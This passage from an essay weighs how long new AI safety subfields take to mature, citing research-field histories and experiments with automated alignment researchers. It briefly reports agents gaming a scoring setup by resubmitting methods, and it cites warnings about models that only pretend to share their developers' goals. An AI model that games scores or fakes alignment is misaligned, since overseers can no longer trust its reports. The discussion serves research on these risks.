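Under MacAskill and Taylor's division, several young subfields count as work on improving the future. They give preventing AI-enabled coups as an example, and mention gradual disempowerment and digital sentience (the possibility that AI systems have feelings) when discussing this kind of work. If they are right, these subfields can do the most good when AI arrives late, which is also when they will have had time to mature. In his reply to *Broad timelines*, Greenblatt called this the counterargument he had most sympathy with. He did not accept that much of the community's work should go into improving the future, or that such work had more leverage later, but he was very uncertain about both.

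Even a founder who accepts the argument has to multiply leverage by probability. If they see a one-in-four chance that AI will take more than ten years, the work needs over three times as much leverage in that case to deserve priority. The small differences in p that an optimist expects would fall far short of that.

Gradual disempowerment fits the long-term group best. In the 2045 scenario, AI is part of the economy for many years before it can automate its own development, which leaves time for people to lose influence gradually and for researchers to study the process. AI welfare is harder to place. It also needs years of conceptual work, but MacAskill and Taylor expect companies to take unusual concerns such as digital sentience more seriously if AI arrives soon, while people who share those concerns still have influence within the companies.

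The Forethought note's estimates imply that work to prevent an American coup matters more if AI arrives early. Taylor puts the chance that the United States gains a decisive lead over all other countries at 85 per cent in the 2027 scenario, 55 per cent in the 2035 one and 35 per cent in the 2045 one. She puts the risk of a coup there, given such a lead, at 22, 10 and 7 per cent. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of an American coup of about 19, 5.5 and 2.5 per cent. Her total risk of extreme concentration of power stays roughly level across the scenarios only because she thinks China becomes more likely to lead. If researchers could remove the same share of the American risk in each scenario, they would reduce it by over seven times as many percentage points in 2027 as in 2045. A subfield concerned with American companies and the American government therefore has good reason to produce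 safeguards within a few years, even if the study of concentrated power takes much longer to mature.

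## The case for leaving much of the work to AI researchers

Estimates such as 15 years for a field to mature assume that people do the work at about the speed they always have. If AI systems soon do much of the research, a young subfield could mature faster, and its founders may want to spend the years before then differently. Some people who accept this premise want to start long projects now because AI systems can finish them, while others want to postpone projects because AI systems will soon make them far easier.

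### Starting what AI systems can finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that a research agenda can be worth writing even if nobody has time to complete it. People can give even an incomplete agenda to the first AI systems able to do alignment research. Without one, they will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. How well people can direct the AI's research depends on how well they already understand the problem.

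Nesov therefore thinks it reasonable to work on questions that people alone would need decades to turn into anything practical, and to get as far as possible in the years or months that remain. His main example is agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason and make decisions. His argument does not depend on AI being likely to arrive late.

Nesov's point concerns salvage value, the share of a project's value that remains if transformative AI arrives before the project is finished. Ord's calculation for his book assumed a salvage value of zero. A half-written agenda may keep much more, because an AI system can start from what exists. A clear statement of a problem, with a way to recognise a solution, would still be useful to an AI researcher. Half-finished software would be worth little if the same AI could write the whole program in an afternoon.

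Nesov's view partly answers Dickens's argument that the new subfields can wait if transformative AI will be able to help with them. On this view, someone still has to define the problem, and an AI that starts from a muddled account of gradual disempowerment may solve the wrong one. In Ord's terms, defining the problem is course setting, and AIs do most of the work it directs.

The commenter Charbel-Raphaël accepted that a future AI would do better with a half-finished paper on decision theory than with nothing, but thought short timelines probably made such work about ten times less useful. He pointed out that deep theory takes time away from testing and monitoring current models and from policy work. He also feared that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas. He suspected motivated reasoning, since people who already do long-term theory would welcome an argument that it still matters.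 Another commenter dismissed the argument as "cope".

A convenient argument should be checked carefully, but its convenience doesn't make it wrong. One check is whether it would change what these researchers do, since someone using it as an excuse would carry on as before. Someone who believed it would write for a different reader. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* listed several such changes, including winning wider acceptance for the research direction, preparing to supervise AI agents, and delaying work that needs a lot of engineering. Another commenter thought researchers should prioritize a framework for verifying an approach, so that people can hand it over, and early evidence of whether it will work.

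Charbel-Raphaël's point about what else researchers could do with their time is harder to answer. Nesov shows that long-term research keeps some value when time is short, but he does not show that it is more valuable than a quick project.

### Putting off what will soon be cheap

The case for delay comes from a thought experiment about space travel called the wait calculation. If engines improve fast enough, a probe that leaves for another star in a few decades will overtake one that leaves today. AI has been making research code easier to write every year, while its ability to choose ideas has improved more slowly. A researcher with more ideas than time should therefore ask whether each one has to be pursued now.

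Suppose the engineering in a project would take T months with today's tools, and that waiting a year halves it. Waiting finishes the project sooner only if

12 + T/2 < T, or T > 24

If a team waited a year before starting a project with a year of engineering, it would finish after 18 months instead of 12, although the work would take only six months. The two-year threshold still favours waiting too much, because it assumes that a team has to keep the tools it started with. Unlike a probe, which cannot change its engine on the way, programmers can switch to a better AI system in the middle of a project. Delaying a software project therefore rarely makes it finish sooner. Delay does save labour, but this is useful only if people have something better to do in the meantime.

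Nesov's argument suggests that if AI systems will soon be good at engineering but slower to become good at choosing and framing questions, people should define problems now and leave the large experiments until later. This argument and the wait calculation look opposed because Nesov had theory in mind, while the wait calculation applies best to code. A founder of AI welfare research who accepted both would spend 2026 working out which observations would count as evidence that a model has preferences, and would postpone testing hundreds of models.

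Some engineering still has to happen early. A small experiment may be the only way to find out whether a concept makes sense, and researchers who never run one may not learn to judge the experiments that AI systems run for them. A demonstration meant to influence a law also has to come before the vote.

### Research with a score

How far people can rely on this division of labour depends on what AI systems can do without them. The strongest results come from problems where a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported an experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it performs as well as it can.

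Two human researchers spent seven days refining four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could share findings and code, reached 0.97 after five more days and cost about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic did not take this as a fundamental limit, because it had tested only one idea with a simple scoring method. It warned that such agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with, and that these features may be absent elsewhere.

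Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) covered more problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a literature survey, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitor checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the outcome on three to five benchmarks (standard tests).

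For each benchmark the score was

(result − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across the set. A method that left even one benchmark no better than before therefore scored zero overall. The agents found methods that worked for all ten problems, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic. The top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

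Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers offered ideas for seven of the problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after about six hours of searching on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent, but the second number is an average across six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human one. The difference in price is clearer, since an agent cost roughly $4 an hour and Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour.

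In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Chen and colleagues warn that the audit covered only the ten behaviours under study, and that they did not check whether the gains would last through heavy training on other tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is more accurate than the bolder title on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

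### How earlier writing steers the agents

Both experiments also give some evidence on Nesov's claim that existing research steers AI researchers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on the problem of models giving in to users' beliefs, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. They ran each version only once, so the result is only suggestive. The agents also stayed close to published work. On the same problem, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, an approach that builds on one earlier paper.

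This supports both Nesov and Charbel-Raphaël. In a subfield with only a few papers, whoever writes them could influence much of later AI research, and their mistakes would spread just as easily.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Both groups had read the same literature, so the comparison shows only that an extra suggestion added nothing once a literature and benchmarks existed. In the April experiment, Anthropic found that giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped a lot, because otherwise they all settled on similar ideas, and that prescribing a detailed workflow made results worse.

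An ambitious founder might conclude that they should leave behind a sound literature and a good test, with plenty of freedom in how to get from one to the other. For the newer subfields, the test is harder to produce. Chen and colleagues say that their agents have nothing to improve against without benchmarks. Kulveit and colleagues called for a measure of disempowerment but did not supply one, so nobody could yet set these agents to work on that problem in the same way. Someone who produced a credible measure in the next two years might achieve more than someone who spent those years trying out remedies.

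### Research without a score

Founding a subfield mostly involves questions whose answers no program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested AI agents on two such questions, taken from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. The agents could not look up the answers, which were not online, and the people who had spent months on each question could judge the results.

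Each agent, again built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors. With very little technical help, the agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised the team's collaborators, since nine of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

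Both authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and close to their own first ideas, but the agents discarded these hypotheses based on tiny or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' automated reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

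The same model succeeded at Chen and colleagues' tasks and failed at these. The agents had different tools in the two studies, but the results probably differed mainly because the tasks did. On the scored problems, an agent learned within an hour or so whether an idea was any good. On the tasks it failed, it had to decide for itself whether a negative result meant a bad hypothesis or a bad experiment, and whether the answer was worth having. Founders of a subfield make such decisions constantly, with less established work to compare against than these agents had.

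Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. When they repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same faults appeared, though that agent found better data and used up its whole budget in about two days. They plan to test stronger models, and the result could change quickly. It shows only that an agenda written for the AI systems of mid-2026 had to specify much more than a question, not that human judgement will still be scarce in 2028.

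### What the companies report

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their own figures on how much of their research AI systems now do. Both companies have commercial reasons to present their products as capable researchers, though each also reports limits.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says people continue to set research priorities,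 and that overall progress is unlikely to keep pace with measures such as the amount of code.

Anthropic's index rates its research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the index draws on about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and that Claude models studied how the work was done and rated it. The rise is so large that an independent rating would probably still show some of it, but the exact share deserves little weight.

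The figures fit the two experiments fairly well. AI systems do a great deal of well-defined work, but people still decide what the work is. AI systems have also taken on longer tasks over time, so the boundary between their work and people's is moving. That favours putting off engineering, but people who want to frame a problem before AI systems can do so have a reason to hurry.

Little of this effort goes to safety so far. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety work took up roughly 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing during one week sampled in July. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative, because it classed work that helped both safety and capability to the same degree as capability work. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training new models. Still,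 an AI welfare agenda would have to compete with established safety topics that already have benchmarks for a small share of one company's resources.

### What faster research does not shorten

When one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts increasingly determine how long the whole process takes. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

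The same law gives a rough idea of how much AI could shorten the founding of a field. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster, the fraction of the original time still needed is

(1 − f) + f/k

If AI did coding, experiments and reading of the literature ten times faster from the start, a field that would normally need 15 years to mature could need far less. It would take about five and a half years if those tasks made up 70 per cent of the work time, but still more than 12 if they made up only 20 per cent. Nobody has measured these shares for the young subfields, but they surely differ. Work on monitoring AI models for signs of a planned coup is mostly technical, whereas research on gradual disempowerment requires economists and political scientists to agree on what counts as losing influence before anyone can test for it.

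AI systems might help with that agreement too, by finding contradictions between definitions or drafting alternatives. But people have to read the arguments and change their minds before they agree, and more output can slow this down. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote 1,601 short papers on ten familiar problems, each meant to be clear enough for a person to check. In a young subfield with thirty active researchers, they could not each read that many in a year, let alone agree about them.

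Establishing trust in AI researchers' work may take even longer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new model is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research has no clear standard of success, and human judgement of it is often wrong in predictable ways. If developers train AI researchers to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. Copies of one model also make similar mistakes, so fifty AI-written papers that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Most sciences eventually correct such errors by trying again, but that may not be possible after a developer releases a dangerous model by mistake.

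Bowkis and colleagues are writing about alignment, and they acknowledge that human research has the same kinds of error. Their concern seems at least as serious for AI welfare, because there is no agreed test of whether a system has feelings, and an AI that studies the question may be studying itself. A laboratory would have good reason to hesitate before changing how it treats its models because of such research, however quickly it arrived. Bowkis and colleagues also list steering a body of research among the tasks that people find hard to supervise, which suggests that handing it to AI systems will be one of the later and riskier steps.

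Even a trusted agenda needs someone to run it. One commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argued that AI agents inside a laboratory will probably ignore any research direction its leaders don't respect, so researchers should focus on building credibility. Another replied that the leaders hardly matter, because competition keeps models that are nearly the best on sale to the public, and outsiders can use them as they like. Others doubted that this would last once models became valuable enough for companies to keep the best ones, or most of their computing power, for themselves.

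By 2026 there was some evidence for each side. The agents in both the April study and the open-ended one cost no more than a modest research grant, and conceptual work on gradual disempowerment would probably cost less. But Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. An outside group that plans to hand its agenda to the best AI models cannot assume it will have access to them.

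AI researchers also cannot observe past changes that nobody recorded. A commenter compared safety research to the study of ageing, which consists largely of following slow changes over many years. Every extra year of data there would make an AI's later work easier. Gradual disempowerment is also a slow change. An AI system in 2030 could analyse in a day how much more governments had come to rely on AI advice since 2026, but only if someone had kept records.

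## How long research fields outside AI safety took to become established

Fifteen years is, if anything, an optimistic guess for how long a new research field takes to become self-sustaining. Snodin and Kinniment judged that eight of their ten technology fields had done so, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, a median of 18 years. The other two were still not self-sustaining after 31 and 40 years. Including them raises the median to 22.5 years, because both had already taken longer than all but one of the eight that had become self-sustaining.

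### How Snodin and Kinniment dated a field

Snodin and Kinniment dated the start of each technology to the year when someone first worked on it deliberately, which may be long after someone first had the idea. For DNA nanotechnology, which builds tiny structures out of DNA, they chose 1982, when Ned Seeman published a paper on making lattices from it. For clean meat, they chose around 1950, when they think Willem van Eelen began trying to grow meat.

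A commenter suspected that Snodin had dated clean meat, the slowest field, from when it was first suggested, but genetic circuits, the fastest, from a later point. Snodin replied that they had applied the same rule to both, and that as far as they knew nobody had worked on genetic circuits until much later. Even so, a single early enthusiast can add decades to the time recorded for a field. Clean meat would have taken eight years instead of 63 if counted from its manufacturing roadmap of about 2005.

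The end date was also a matter of judgement. Snodin and Kinniment gave their reasons for each field's date in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*.

| Field | Self-sustaining from | Main reason for choosing that year |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had fusion programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought researchers together, and they agreed on aims |
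| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers built the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* demonstrated the first designed circuits |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | A large US nanotechnology programme began, and several groups were at work |
| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers learned how to avoid the extreme inflammation that injected RNA caused |
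| Clean meat | 2013 | Mark Post presented a hamburger at a televised tasting |

Some of these choices are fairly arbitrary. Kinniment picked 1955 for fusion partly because it was about halfway between false reports of success in 1951 and full declassification in 1958. She and Snodin spent 10 to 20 hours on most fields, relying largely on Wikipedia and web searches. An error of three years would hardly matter for clean meat, but it could change the figure for genetic circuits from five years to two or eight.

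### What fields had before they could support themselves

For each year of a field's history, Snodin and Kinniment also recorded which of 29 factors were present, such as funding, prototypes and famous supporters. Fields with fewer than 13 factors were unlikely to become self-sustaining in the following year, while those with more than 20 had a fairly good chance. The same person recorded a field's factors and chose the date it became self-sustaining, so they may have been tempted to pick a year in which several factors appeared together. When Snodin shifted the dates at random, typically by about three years, the relationship weakened somewhat but did not disappear.

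Early prototypes first appeared between the start date and the end date in all eight successful fields. In seven of the eight, practical designs, a network of researchers and funding from sources that accepted a high risk of failure also first appeared in that period. A prominent paper and a belief that the technology would matter usually did too. Some of these conditions are easy to meet. The funding only had to exceed $1 million a year in 1990 dollars (about $2 million in 2021 dollars), and five researchers in regular contact could count as a network.

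Most fields became self-sustaining without a prestigious advocate, international competition or much public recognition, all of which founders often seek. Risk-tolerant funding alone was not enough. Some fields had it for more than ten years before they could support themselves, and both of the unsuccessful fields had it for at least a decade.

One of those fields was atomically precise manufacturing, which aims to build objects atom by atom. The other was Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme to reverse ageing. Neither had a prototype in 2020, and mainstream scientists opposed both. None of the eight successful fields had either problem in the year it became self-sustaining. But both unsuccessful fields had extremely ambitious goals, which could explain the opposition, the missing prototypes and the slow growth.

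Snodin warns that he and Kinniment favoured large technologies with well-documented histories, and that they found it hard to identify fields that had made some progress and then stalled. They probably knew about the two stalled fields they included through contacts with effective altruists, rationalists and futurists, who may be unusually interested in ideas that mainstream scientists reject. Smaller fields might become self-sustaining faster than the ones they studied, but new fields in general probably fail more often than the two in ten in their sample.

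Snodin tried to account for the two unfinished fields with the Kaplan-Meier method, which estimates waiting times when some waits have not ended, and got a mean of 31 years. This figure depends heavily on clean meat, which took 63 years, because the method in effect assumes that both unfinished fields will take that long too. Snodin says the numbers are not forecasts for a typical field. Only genetic circuits became self-sustaining in less than 16 years, so quick success was rare even in a sample made up mostly of successes.

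### Fields measured by their papers

Researchers can compare far more fields by counting papers, although the counts cannot show when a field could support itself. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2022) used about 1.5 million papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work before or alongside formal publication. Researchers label each paper they post with one or more subjects from a list, which gave the study 175 fields, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. The total number of papers doubled every six years, so the study measured each field by its share of the papers posted in a given year.

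In most of the fields they analysed, the share rose fairly quickly and then fell more slowly. They described this pattern with a Gumbel curve:

G(t) = (1/β) × e^(−z) × e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the time at which the field's share peaks, and β is the width of the curve. A field with a small β rises and falls abruptly, as research on the pricing of securities did, while one with a large β, such as materials science, does both slowly. The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields that Singh and colleagues analysed.

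The peak of this curve does not mark when a field matures or starts to die. The total number of papers doubled every six years, so a field whose share halved in that time still produced as many papers as before. The curve is more useful for comparing early and late work. Singh and colleagues defined a field's creation stage as the first 2.5 per cent of the area under its curve. For a field that peaked in year 12 with a β of 5, this stage would end after about five and a half years.

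Papers from the creation stage had two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in the last stage. They combined more distant subjects, and their authors had worked in about 17 fields over their careers, compared with eight for late-stage authors. These papers were also the most disruptive, meaning that later researchers tended to cite them without citing the work they had built on. The most-cited papers came in the next stage, well before the peak. Singh and colleagues could follow only authors with a registered identifier, who are a small and biased group. Still, the pattern suggests that a few people from different disciplines can produce a field's most influential work while the field is very small.

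The sample contains few short-lived fields. Singh and colleagues required at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and three years of data on either side of it. These criteria removed 103 of the 175 fields. A field that was active for only six years would not qualify, however useful its results. The initial 175 also left out topics that never got their own subject label. The study therefore describes the growth of fields that lasted, and a founder cannot use it to estimate how likely a new field is to last or to learn what short-lived fields achieved.

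Krauss (2025), *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, has a similar limitation. Krauss traced the origins of more than 350 major fields and concluded that they consistently began with a new method or tool, rather than with a particular theory, a large team or more funding. About a quarter of the fields, including computer science and x-ray crystallography, are themselves methods. New statistical techniques, x-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible.

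Prototypes were important in Snodin and Kinniment's data. In five of their eight successful fields, a relevant advance in manufacturing technique came roughly 10 to 25 years before the field could support itself. But working backwards from successful fields misses the new methods that never led to one. Quantum computing also fits the pattern less well, because Shor's algorithm did more than any device to make people take the field seriously. Snodin and Kinniment found no other field in which a theoretical result had such a dramatic effect, so founders who have only a theory have little reason to expect the same.

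### Bioethics was ready when governments asked

Bioethics resembles a safety subfield more closely than fusion or clean meat does because it had no technology to build. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), part of his research for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, uses bioethics as its main example. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016 and partly because good sources existed, so fields that left little record were unlikely to be included.

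Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and other new treatments then raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated. Theologians, philosophers and others began to work on these questions full-time and founded the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, in 1969. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics followed in 1971, and within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

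Bioethicists soon helped to write the principles behind US federal regulation of research on people. In 1974 Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to identify those principles. After nearly four years of monthly discussions, the Commission published *The Belmont Report* in 1978, nine years after the field's first major institute was founded. The report's main author was Tom Beauchamp, who had joined the Kennedy Institute in about 1973. HHS, the US health department, then revised and expanded its research rules based on the Commission's work.

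The nine-year figure excludes some of the preparation. Scientists and theologians had been discussing the new medicine at conferences since the early 1960s, so the field arguably took about 15 years to become established. As with clean meat, the length depends on who counts as the founder.

Bioethicists also changed hospitals and medical schools. A 1983 survey found ethics committees in 4.3 per cent of larger American hospitals. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985 about 60 per cent of hospitals had one. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered another survey required a course in medical ethics. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, 84 per cent required one by 1984.

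The growth in required courses was probably smaller than this. *Time for a unified approach to medical ethics* gives the same percentage for 1985, but as the share of responding schools that taught "human values" in the first two years. By 1989 only 43 of 127 schools, about a third, had a required course in medical ethics, though 100 covered the subject within other courses. Going from none to a third in 17 years is still a large change. Publishers had no market for a textbook before schools required the subject. When schools needed one, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by the bioethicists Beauchamp and James Childress, was available.

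Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent only $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, on things such as institutes, workshops and visiting scholars. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists, but that the funders were lucky to have such a large effect.

American bioethicists were lucky partly because the American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience. In Europe, where new treatments were just as disruptive, medical organisations kept their authority and bioethicists had far less influence. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated rules for euthanasia with the legal authorities and gave bioethicists no part in any major decision. A new AI safety subfield is therefore likely to have most influence on questions that companies, regulators and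 older professions have left open.

Early influence also lasts. Generations of American doctors learned medical ethics from the bioethicists' principles, and the first laws and court decisions still have a disproportionate effect. People disagree about whether the result was better than what doctors would have produced. A safety subfield that supplies the first rules on a subject could shape what follows as much as bioethics did, and its mistakes could be just as hard to correct.

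A field's readiness does not determine when it will get an opportunity. The neoliberal movement began in 1938, when 26 thinkers met to discuss how to revive economic liberalism. Their successors developed the ideas for decades, and governments adopted many of them only when high inflation and weak growth discredited existing policies in the 1970s. Neoliberals waited more than thirty years for their opportunity, compared with less than ten for bioethicists. Muehlhauser also doubts that other movements can copy the neoliberals, whose policies benefited big businesses and wealthy people who could pay to promote them.

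### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that had grown very little in decades. Cryonics is the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and only about 250 people had been preserved by the time of his study. Molecular nanotechnology, essentially the same field as the atomically precise manufacturing that Snodin and Kinniment studied, has had advocates since the mid-1980s but little funding or scientific attention. Because this field is one of the few failures in both studies, together they provide even less evidence about failure than they appear to.

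In both fields, the early advocates wrote for the public before doing much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in closely related fields. Those scientists resented the publicity and tried to keep the newcomers out. According to one cryonics advocate, who may be biased, researchers who study the freezing of living tissue threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. They also changed the rules of their professional society to block new members who supported cryonics.

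Molecular nanotechnology was similarly excluded. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative helped DNA nanotechnology become self-sustaining, but it largely shut out Eric Drexler, who had founded the older field of molecular nanotechnology. It instead funded work in chemistry and materials science that seemed more feasible.

The simplest explanation for scientists' doubts about both fields is that the fields' central claims may be wrong. Muehlhauser acknowledges this and is very uncertain whether the hostility made much difference. Still, a new safety subfield would be unwise to risk the same conflict, because it needs people from older disciplines. If its founders expect transformative AI soon, they have a reason to approach the public and governments early, perhaps before they have much research to show. Bioethicists did advise governments early, but they already had full-time scholars and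 a body of written work when the commissions began.

### What carries over to a safety subfield

A subfield founded in January 2025 would become self-sustaining in about 2043 if it took the median 18 years, or in 2030 if it developed as quickly as genetic circuits did. Neither date is an estimate of when someone could first use its results, because Snodin and Kinniment did not record that. Singh and colleagues did not record it either, since their curves track papers rather than how people used them.

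A field can become self-sustaining decades before it produces practical results, or it can produce them first. Snodin and Kinniment estimate that fusion research has been self-sustaining since 1955, but fusion still provides no commercial electricity. Bioethicists helped write the basis for federal rules while their institutes still relied heavily on funding from a few foundations. A safety subfield that produces principles, tests or draft laws is closer to bioethics, because a government can adopt these as soon as they are written. If the subfield also needs a new technology, such as a reliable way to detect feelings in an AI system, the histories of slower fields such as fusion are a better guide.

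Bioethics shows that a young field can shape the law within about a decade, but it is a single, unusually successful case, so it does not show how often this happens. It is fairly clear that the field succeeded because bioethicists had already done enough work to be the obvious people to ask when Congress, the courts and the medical schools needed answers. Founders of a safety subfield cannot decide when a government will call on them, but they can have a few trained people and a usable draft ready.

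Becoming self-sustaining may also be a poor measure of a field's success. A commenter on Snodin's post pointed out that a field could sustain itself on money from several companies that wanted to bias its researchers, for instance to avoid regulation. Such a field might do less good than one that depended on a few well-intentioned funders. AI safety clearly faces this risk, because the companies that its researchers study are also among its richest potential funders.

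## How long earlier AI safety subfields took

Five AI safety subfields that began before 2024 took between about one and six years, with a median of about five, to get from their best-known founding work to first use by an AI company or a government. That is much less than the 18 years that the fields Snodin and Kinniment studied typically needed to become self-sustaining, but first use is an easier milestone. Several of the five subfields also have histories that go back further than their founding papers.

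### Learning from human feedback

Some goals are hard to write down as a formula but easy to recognise. Few programmers could specify a good backflip, for example, but anyone can say which of two attempts looks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements to train AI systems. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict the answers. If R(A) is the total reward it assigns to clip A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

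e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The system being trained then learned to maximise the predicted reward, while people kept comparing new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

The basic idea predates Christiano and colleagues, who cite experiments with human feedback from as early as 2009 and describe their own contribution as making it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks. In one of those earlier systems, TAMER, people scored an agent's actions directly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts TAMER among the first approaches similar to today's. The subfield therefore began in about 2009 or in 2017, depending on whether one dates it from the idea or the practical method.

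Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote the 2017 paper together, so the subfield had people at two leading laboratories from the start. By 2019 researchers were applying the method to language models. In January 2021 OpenAI gave its customers an early version of InstructGPT, a language model trained on people's rankings of its answers. A year later OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls this the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. The full research paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, came out in March 2022, more than a year after customers started using the models.

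Customer demand was a large part of the reason the first product came 3.6 years after the founding paper. Earlier language models continued the user's text instead of doing what the user asked. OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times as large. Even a company with no interest in safety would have wanted this improvement. The researchers could also use existing training algorithms, although the human judgements were expensive. Lambert recalls that groups outside the big companies doubted the method for some time, partly because they could not afford the $100,000 to $1 million that this data cost.

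ChatGPT came out in November 2022, nearly two years after the method's first commercial use, so it cannot explain the subfield's early success. The method helped make ChatGPT possible. By 2026 it had a printed textbook and was one of a larger set of techniques for turning a raw language model into a product. But it has not solved the safety problem that motivated some of the early work. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that such training is not robust against a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals.

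### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out the steps by which a neural network arrives at its output. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) credit the term to the researcher Chris Olah and date its first public use to a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020.

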